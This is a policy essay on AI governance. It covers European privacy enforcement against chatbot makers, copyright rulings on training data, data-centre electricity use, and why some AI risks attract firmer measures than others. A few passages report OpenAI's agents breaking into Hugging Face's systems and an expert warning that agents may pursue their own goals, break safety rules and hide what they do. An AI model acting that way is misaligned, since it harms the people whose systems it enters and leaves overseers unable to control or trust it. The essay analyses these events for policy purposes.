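### A Belgian order on sensitive conversations

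Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), applied these rules to an app for building personalised chatbots, after a complaint that the company had no valid legal basis for training on users' data. It treated ordinary and sensitive conversations separately, according to its press release of 17 November 2026, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

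The regulator sided with the company on ordinary conversations. It agreed that the company had a legitimate interest in making its chatbots more coherent and relevant, that it needed the conversations for this, and that people who use a chatbot can reasonably expect their conversations to be used for training. The company had also put several safeguards in place.

The company lost on the issue of sensitive data, such as information about health, sexual orientation or religious belief. The regulator also counts data as sensitive if someone could infer such facts from it. Companies may process sensitive data only in a few situations, for example with the person's explicit consent, and this company had not obtained consent for training. It had also told users too little about what it did with their data.

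The regulator issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to comply. After that, each of two breaches would cost the company €1,000 a day, or €730,000 in total over a full year if neither were fixed. Either side had 30 days to appeal.

The distinction between the two kinds of data will be hard to apply. Someone who asks a chatbot to remind her to buy insulin reveals that she, or someone close to her, probably has diabetes. A developer that wants to train on such conversations must either ask for explicit consent or remove the sensitive messages first, and the filtering techniques the Report describes will miss some of those messages.

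### Fines and informal pressure

In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the best-known privacy fine against an AI developer, the €15 million that Italy's regulator, the Garante, imposed on OpenAI in 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis, given people too little information, failed to report a data breach properly and operated without age checks.

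The court ruled on which regulator could act, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, as *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, explains. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with its main European office in one EU country answers chiefly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no office in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, but its Irish office gained recognition in February 2024. The court held that the Garante had therefore lost its power to decide by the time it issued the fine nine months later.

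The article objects that the Irish regulator may have no power over conduct that ended before the Irish office existed, so perhaps nobody can punish that conduct. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no office in the EU. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek might end all of those investigations by opening an EU office.

The Garante has also fined smaller companies. It fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025 because the company had no legal basis for processing users' data and no age checks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It fined Character.AI, which lets users chat with virtual characters, €158,000 in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists poor information for users, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors among the reasons.

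A large fine can take years to collect. Ireland's regulator has fined companies of all kinds about €4.5 billion, but they have paid barely €20 million (less than 0.5%), according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything.

Informal pressure has arguably achieved more. The Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts for nearly a year. When Meta resumed in 2025, it gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object. In 2024 the regulator took X to court over the training of its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts from that period.

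AI agents that can read a user's email raise a newer privacy problem, because the people who exchange messages with that user may never have used the agent or known it was there. Several companies planned to train models on private messages their agents had read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. The regulator told them this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. A few weeks earlier, X had suspended training on information its agent had gathered about third parties, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

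These results came faster than any fine. But the Irish statement does not name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether they keep their commitments. Cross-Border Data Forum also points out that informal engagement, unlike a formal decision, sets no precedent from which other companies can learn the rules.

### What courts have decided about training data

In the United States, the main question is whether training is "fair use", which needs no permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one that does something new with the work, is more likely to be fair. European law has no general fair-use rule, only specific exceptions.

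| Case | Court and date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Federal court in California, June 2025 | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court in London, November 2025 | An image model that stores no copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy |
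| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional court in Munich, November 2025 | A language model that has memorised song lyrics contains copies of them |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | US appeals court in Philadelphia, September 2026 | Training a competing legal search engine on editors' summaries was not fair use |

Both Californian rulings depended heavily on their own facts, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. In the Meta case, the judge suggested that other authors could win if they showed that a model floods the market with competing books. Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Mills (2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The judge had already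 ruled that the training was fair, and the remaining claims concerned pirated copies, so the word "benchmark" is somewhat overstated. A developer that bought and scanned every book might owe its author nothing beyond the purchase price.

The Thomson Reuters ruling is the first by an American appeals court on AI training and fair use. The start-up Ross Intelligence wanted its search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and borrowed the wording of many questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions on the Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

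In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". They stressed that Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned existing text from court opinions that nobody owns. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

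Opinions on the ruling tend to follow the interests of the groups that publish them. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for a group that represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026), from a group that favours fair use, argues that the judges misapplied "merger", the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. The finding that Ross was building a direct competitor for a very similar purpose seems the hardest part of the ruling to apply to a general chatbot that writes code and poems. It would apply better to a chatbot that summarises the day's news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper.

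Ross had closed in 2021, five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Dozens of similar cases are pending. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) counts eight new ones in that month.

The two European rulings, issued a week apart on different kinds of model, have different implications for a company that trains abroad. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain. Under the London court's approach, a developer could train an image model in Texas and sell it in Britain without infringing British copyright, if the model stores no copies. The Munich court treated memorised lyrics as copies inside the model, so training elsewhere might not protect a developer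 in Germany. Both were first-instance decisions and open to appeal.

### The EU's duties before anyone sues

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable, for example through a file instructing web crawlers not to visit the site. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these reservations, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

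The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and, for most companies, the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped. It doesn't require a list of individual works. A newspaper could find its website in a summary, but a novelist might see only the name of a dataset and have to work out whether it contains her book. The Commission can fine companies for breaching these duties, as it can for breaching the Act's safety duties.

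### How much electricity do data centres use?

The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's use. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. The Report puts AI's share of data centres' energy capacity at 10–28%. If its share of their electricity use is the same, AI used roughly 42 to 116 terawatt-hours in 2024. Data centres' share of electricity use varies widely by place, and in Ireland it was more than a fifth of metered electricity that year.

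The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, renewable power and reuse of waste heat every year. The Commission publishes totals but keeps the figures for each site confidential. The AI Act separately requires developers to document a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy consumption, and regulators can ask to see it. Neither rule lets the public find out how much electricity a particular chatbot uses. European data centres also use only about 15% of the world's data-centre electricity, compared with 45% for American ones.

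Some general laws do more than require reporting. The EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of power stations and other large polluters. If a new data centre in Frankfurt makes a gas plant run longer, the plant's owner needs more permits from a limited supply, so in principle someone else must emit less. The United States has no national cap of this kind.

The voluntary schemes are much less demanding. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched the sustainable-AI coalition at the Paris summit. It asks members to cooperate on research and common ways to measure AI's environmental effects, but it doesn't limit energy use. The voluntary principles on efficient AI from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi don't oblige governments to build or buy anything. In the summit's declaration, governments also link efficiency to cost, and hope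 that affordable systems will expand access to AI.

### The rebound effect

Wider access is a good aim, but it can use up the energy that efficiency saves. Suppose a chatbot answers a million queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, using 300 kilowatt-hours. If its developer halves the energy per query and the number of queries triples, the chatbot will use 450 kilowatt-hours a day, 50% more than before.

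Whether the improvement increased electricity use depends on why people asked more questions. If queries would have tripled anyway, the old model would have used 900 kilowatt-hours, so the improvement saved half of that. If queries grew only because the chatbot became cheaper, the improvement added 150 kilowatt-hours. Most real cases presumably lie between the two.

An efficiency standard limits the energy used per query or per computer, but not the number of queries or computers, so total energy use can still rise. A cap on total emissions can at least limit the damage to the climate, however many queries people make.

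### How the measures score

| Risk | Measure | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | GDPR | A legal basis for processing personal data, with stricter rules for sensitive data | 5 |
| Loss of privacy | Promises to the Irish regulator | No training on private messages | 3 |
| Copyright infringement | National copyright laws | Permission from the owner, unless an exception applies | 5 |
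| Copyright infringement | EU AI Act | A copyright policy and a public summary of training data | 5 |
| Environmental damage | EU reporting rules | Annual figures from larger data centres | 5 |
| Environmental damage | EU emissions trading | Permits for power stations' emissions, under a cap | 5 |
| Environmental damage | Sustainable-AI coalition | Cooperation on research and measurement | 2 |
| Environmental damage | New Delhi principles | Voluntary guidance | 1 |

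The companies' promises to the Irish regulator score only 3 because they are voluntary, though the regulator can enforce the GDPR if the companies break them. The reporting rules score 5, but a data centre can comply with them while doubling its electricity use every year.

### Harms outside existing law

Privacy law is poorly suited to AI that infers private facts from public information. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models people's Reddit posts and asked for details such as the writers' location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and the model inferred from this unusual manoeuvre that the writer was in Melbourne.

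A company that built profiles of Europeans this way would need a legal basis under the GDPR, and the Belgian decision suggests that it would often need explicit consent too. But the GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may not cover a man who pastes his former partner's public posts into a chatbot to work out where she lives. Laws against stalking could still apply to what he does next. Deleting her data from the model's training set would not help her, because he supplies the posts himself. Many American state privacy laws exempt publicly available information.

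Copyright protects particular works but not a style. An illustrator could lose most of her commissions to a model that imitates her style, even if its developer had paid for every picture in the training data. She would have no claim for infringement, and her loss would be closer to the Report's labour market risk than to its copyright risk.

The EU's emissions cap doesn't cover the water that data centres use or the mining of metals for their chips. Water use is regulated mostly through local permits, and a drought in one valley barely shows in national figures. Residents there couldn't find out from the EU's database how much water a nearby data centre was drawing, because it shows the public only totals.

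## Why do some named risks have agreed measures and others not?

Enforceable rules address privacy, copyright and loss of control fairly directly. Older laws on competition and emissions partly cover market concentration and environmental damage. The measures for jobs and the AI R&D divide are mostly voluntary funding, research and a few duties to inform.

Five explanations are worth testing against this pattern:

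- **Evidence:** governments and companies act on the risks that researchers have documented best.
- **Developer's control:** they act where a developer can reduce the risk by changing its own model.
- **Existing law:** they act where a court or regulator already had power over the harm.
- **National gain:** governments leave alone the risks that benefit them.
- **Agreed remedies:** they act where experts agree on what would help.

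The table shows whether each explanation correctly predicts how firm the measures against each risk are. The answers are judgments, and a reader could reasonably give the opposite answer in some cases.

| Risk | Evidence | Developer's control | Existing law | National gain | Agreed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI R&D divide | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
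| Market concentration | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Environmental damage | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Loss of privacy | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Copyright infringement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |

### Do measures follow the evidence?

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report called the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with several other risks. Loss of control still has stronger measures than some other named risks. Companies had already signed the Seoul commitments when the report was published. The EU's Code of Practice followed in July 2025, and California's safety law took effect in January 2026.

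The breach of Hugging Face's systems, probably the strongest real-world evidence so far, came months later. In its study of the breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they are doing. The EU was able to question OpenAI under binding rules only because legislators had passed them before such a case occurred.

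The evidence of market concentration is strong, and the Report describes a consensus that concentration is high. Yet governments addressed it at the summits in only one obscure phrase, in Paris. The R&D divide is also easy to document, since researchers can count chips and models, but no government has an enforceable duty to narrow it.

Job losses fit the explanation better, because researchers can't yet say how many people will lose their jobs to AI. They do know a good deal about the harm itself. According to studies cited in the International AI Safety Report, people who lose a job involuntarily can earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years, even after finding new work, and their risk of dying rises by 50–100% in the first year.

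The evidence on AI's emissions is fairly clear too, but it can't be the reason the EU caps power stations' emissions, because that cap has been in place since 2005.

A government might sensibly act on weak evidence if the possible harm were enormous. That would explain the attention to loss of control, but not the neglect of market concentration. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated the centralisation of power through AI about as likely as misalignment to cause a catastrophe.

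### Can a developer fix it?

Companies have written thresholds for loss of control but none for effects on jobs. This is because a developer can test whether a model is good at hacking and withhold it if it is, but the developer can't set wages at, for example, an insurance company.

It also explains differences within a single risk. Thresholds and tests address AI systems that evade control, but do much less about people who stop checking a system that works as intended. Privacy law can stop a developer from training on private messages, but may not apply to a man who uses a chatbot to work out where his former partner lives. In both cases, the rules are weaker where the model has no fault to correct. Copyright law also treats copying a picture differently from imitating a style, but this is weaker support for the explanation because the law left styles unprotected long before AI.

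The explanation does not hold for environmental damage. Developers could limit their own energy use, since they choose how large a model to train and often where its electricity comes from. But none of the three frontier safety frameworks compared earlier contains such a limit.

A developer's lack of control over wages is a reason for the company not to promise much, but it doesn't explain what governments do or excuse a labour ministry from acting. Saeri and colleagues argue that the structural causes of inequality and concentrated power are a matter for competition policy and labour protections "rather than developer safety teams". Governments can extend unemployment benefits or bring back wage insurance without help from OpenAI.

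### Did a law already apply?

Publishing someone's medical records or copying a novel without permission could break the law long before ChatGPT, so the victims had somewhere to complain. Competition authorities and the EU's emissions cap also existed before the AI boom. Even California's new rule on layoffs caused by AI amends an older law on notice. But a claims handler in Sacramento has nowhere to complain about being replaced with software, because her employer may lawfully do it, and a university in Kenya can't sue anyone for its lack of chips.

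There is little international law on jobs. A 1982 International Labour Organization convention covers layoffs, including those made for technological reasons. It requires employers to inform and consult workers' representatives and to notify the authorities. About three dozen countries have ratified it, but the United States, the United Kingdom, China and India have not. The convention doesn't prevent an employer from automating a job, and the organization can't fine a country that ignores it.

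Loss of control is the exception: no regulator had specific authority over it in 2023, so governments created new bodies, including AI safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models 33 months after the Bletchley summit. Governments could presumably build an institution for another risk about as quickly if they wanted one.

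This explanation is also somewhat circular. Privacy has firm measures because legislators passed privacy laws, but that doesn't explain why they never gave similar protection to people who lose their jobs to automation.

### Do governments benefit from the risk?

A government can see the concentration of a market in its own country as a national success. The United States used the New Delhi summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partner countries to build "sovereign" capabilities, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Each sale would give the buyer better access to AI but also make it more dependent on American suppliers. The US government seems unlikely to propose a summit text against that dependence.

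Summit hosts have their own interests. The New Delhi summit's organiser, Abhishek Singh, said in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* that one aim was "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* adds that the Indian government seemed content to seek investment from technology companies it had criticised.

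This explanation also fits the EU's cases against Amazon and Microsoft, because strict rules on cloud services mostly burden American companies. It fits less well with an American court's restrictions on Google's exclusive deals, since Google is American too. It fits privacy and copyright even less. Looser rules would give a country's developers more data, yet American authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from an American developer.

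Governments have mixed incentives to prevent job losses from AI. None benefits from having more unemployed voters, but the American government may collect more tax when an insurer automates work it used to send to Nairobi. Incentives are also mixed for loss of control. No government wants it, but the International AI Safety Report notes that governments may spend less on managing risks where they see a trade-off with international competition.

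However, motives are hard to establish. A government that ignores market concentration because it profits from it behaves much like one that doesn't know what to do about it.

### Do experts agree on remedies?

Disagreement about remedies is a plausible reason why the measures on jobs, the R&D divide and market concentration are weak. For jobs, the evidence on retraining is mixed. On the R&D divide, some people want chips and others want data in local languages. For market concentration, more developers would mean more competition but also more models to inspect.

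Agreement on a solution doesn't fully explain which risks have measures. Authors and developers disagree deeply about whether training on a book should require payment, but judges have to rule on copyright cases anyway. The United States has no national cap on emissions, even though engineers know how to cut them and economists have long recommended putting a price on them.

Loss of control may be the most useful case for policymakers because legislators agreed on procedures without having to agree on a solution. Nobody knows how to train a model that is reliably safe, so legislators required developers to test their models, publish their plans and report incidents. They could take a similar approach to the risk to jobs, for example by requiring large employers to report which posts they have automated or stopped filling.

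It is uncertain how much experts disagree about remedies. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but not which measures would work. They suggest a separate study to find out.

### Which explanations hold up?

Developers' control over a risk and existing law together best explain which risks have agreed measures. Older laws explain the measures on emissions, which developers' control can't, while developers' control explains the measures on loss of control, which no older law covered. Neither factor applies to jobs or the R&D divide.

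This fit could be a coincidence. There are only seven cases, the judgments are loose, and five explanations can be paired in ten ways, so at least one pair was quite likely to match. National gain may also matter more at summits than it appears to in the table, because a summit text needs the consent of the governments that benefit from the status quo, whereas a legislature can pass a law over a foreign government's objections.

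### Should summits keep to catastrophic risks?

Some critics think the summits were right to leave most of these subjects out at first and should not have added them later. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, told Transformer before the New Delhi meeting that its seven working groups risked diluting what Bletchley had started. He said a good consultant would recommend pushing one subject, or maybe two.

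Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development. She and her co-authors have proposed two tracks. A small group of leading AI countries and companies would deal with the safety of advanced AI, and a larger group would consider how AI can serve the public interest.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Trager and colleagues (2025) credit the early summits' achievements to their format, regular schedule and ability to secure concrete commitments. They want a more formal structure to replace what they describe as an improvised sequence of meetings.

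Singh rejected the charge that New Delhi lacked focus. He said that frontier safety was still under discussion, but also that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". A few months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in was not the worst outcome, but it makes his reassurance less convincing.

The case for a narrow agenda is that a dangerous model can cause harm in every country, whereas each country can decide how to support its own unemployed. International agreements take a lot of work, so governments should save them for problems they can't solve alone. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a way to choose those problems. They identify four factors that favour international action:

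- cross-border externalities, where one country's choices affect people in others
- regulatory arbitrage, where companies can move to the place with the weakest rules
- uneven governance capacity, where some governments can't manage a problem by themselves
- interoperability, where compatible rules benefit everyone

Loss of control involves all four factors, but risks that aren't catastrophic can also belong on the agenda. The loss of outsourced jobs involves the first and third. Carbon dioxide from a power station in Texas has the same warming effect in Kenya as in Texas. Data-labelling platforms that move to avoid labour standards involve the second factor, and developers can likewise train models wherever copyright law is most lenient.

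By contrast, the length of unemployment benefits in California has little to do with any of the four factors. The factors therefore support international action on parts of most of the seven risks, and it would be a mistake to assign each risk entirely to either summits or national politics.

### Harms without an owner

The opposite criticism is that the summits never took the broader harms seriously. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central and now seem to have disappeared. The New Delhi summit recorded 600,000 participants, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, but civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. A panel that raised these problems was the last session of the last day, in a distant room. The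 summit also clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Alanoca and Okolo object that Paris and New Delhi moved away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions, and Velasco would probably agree. *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) describes much the same shift. Transformer blames a crowded agenda, while Alanoca and Okolo blame the influence of companies. Velasco and Okolo both helped to write the Report, so they know its list of risks well.

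Many people in poorer countries also saw the early agenda as too narrow. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* describes the New Delhi summit as challenging that agenda by treating AI as a route to development. It also reports doubts about whether the declaration would change anything.

If summits leave AI's effects on jobs to national governments, someone at the national level has to act. But a government can leave the problem to employers, and an employer can say that its competitors gave it no choice. Saeri and colleagues call this an "accountability sink", in which responsibility is spread across so many actors that none of them holds it. As with AI, the public is the most exposed group in aviation and medicine, but mandatory standards and liability give companies in those industries a strong reason to prevent harm. Comparable rules for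 AI are new or missing.

In the researchers' survey, experts estimated that power centralisation, unemployment and environmental harm each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over five years, even with mitigations. According to the researchers, many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance as intolerable. The problem of who owns these risks would remain even if the true figures were much lower.

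However, putting a subject on a summit's agenda doesn't make anyone responsible for it. The New Delhi summit covered almost every subject, but governments mostly just took note of them. In Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, Maciel argues that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives, and that the new charters and platforms added to an already crowded field. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls for measurable indicators and accountability. Without these, Velasco's second track could become a place to send subjects that the leading countries would rather not discuss.

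The lack of agreed measures in the summit texts therefore seems a fault mainly for problems that no single government can solve, such as the R&D divide and the loss of outsourced work. State and federal legislators have most of the responsibility for claims handlers in California.

### The case for reforming institutions

A third position gives less importance to summits and thresholds. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a research organisation called STABL and explains the view behind it. All three contributed to the Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and the others as writers.

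Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share that view, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take only the obstacles seriously, and try to protect existing jobs and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues themselves take both seriously.

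The three researchers use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years, partly for good safety reasons. The researchers want to ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the trials and a sceptic may only point out the delay.

They reason similarly about risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on aligning models or restricting who has them. They favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of these. On this view, the lack of a summit promise on jobs matters less than an unemployment office that can't process a sudden rise in claims. The risk from the single point of failure at ten hospitals also depends partly on whether their staff can still read scans without AI.

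Resilience suits the systemic risks better than a threshold does, because a hospital or a labour ministry can prepare without knowing which model will cause the trouble. But the essay launches a research programme and doesn't assign tasks to anyone. Someone also has to be responsible for resilience, and a hospital with a tight budget may not pay staff to practise a skill they might never use.

The argument also relies on organisations changing more slowly than AI, which gives them time to adapt before the full effects arrive. If AI automates AI research, they may have much less time. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. Their approach is also compatible with thresholds, since alignment remains one of their defences.

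### How climate policy differs

The Report does not recommend policies, and no separate body negotiates over its findings. In climate policy, by contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science without prescribing policy, and governments negotiate under a UN treaty. The panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the treaty in 1992. The negotiators can also ask the panel for reports. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they requested one on 1.5°C of warming, which the IPCC delivered in 2018.

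AI has the scientific half of this arrangement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will report to the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, but the Dialogue only discusses AI governance. By this comparison, AI lacks a body that can turn the Report's findings into commitments, and the absence of recommendations in the Report is not a flaw.

The comparison with the IPCC fails in several respects. One is the role of governments, which help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted a stronger link between governments and the AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Independence protects the panel's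 findings, but it also makes it easier for governments to ignore summaries they never approved.

The panel's independence from industry is less certain. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Companies also hold much of the evidence about their own models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

The AI panel also reports every year, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The statement in the Report's January 2025 edition that AI could not undermine human control was out of date in less than two years. On the IPCC's timetable, the next edition would have appeared in 2031 or 2032. But reporting every year leaves less time for the reviews that make IPCC reports so hard to dispute.

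Climate negotiators can also use a single unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. No single unit covers a lost job, a leaked medical record and an AI agent that escapes its test environment, so one treaty with one target would make little sense for all seven risks. Separate agreements seem more realistic, and governments could use the existing climate treaty for AI's emissions.

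Even that treaty is a reason for modest expectations, because global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than when the IPCC published its first assessment.
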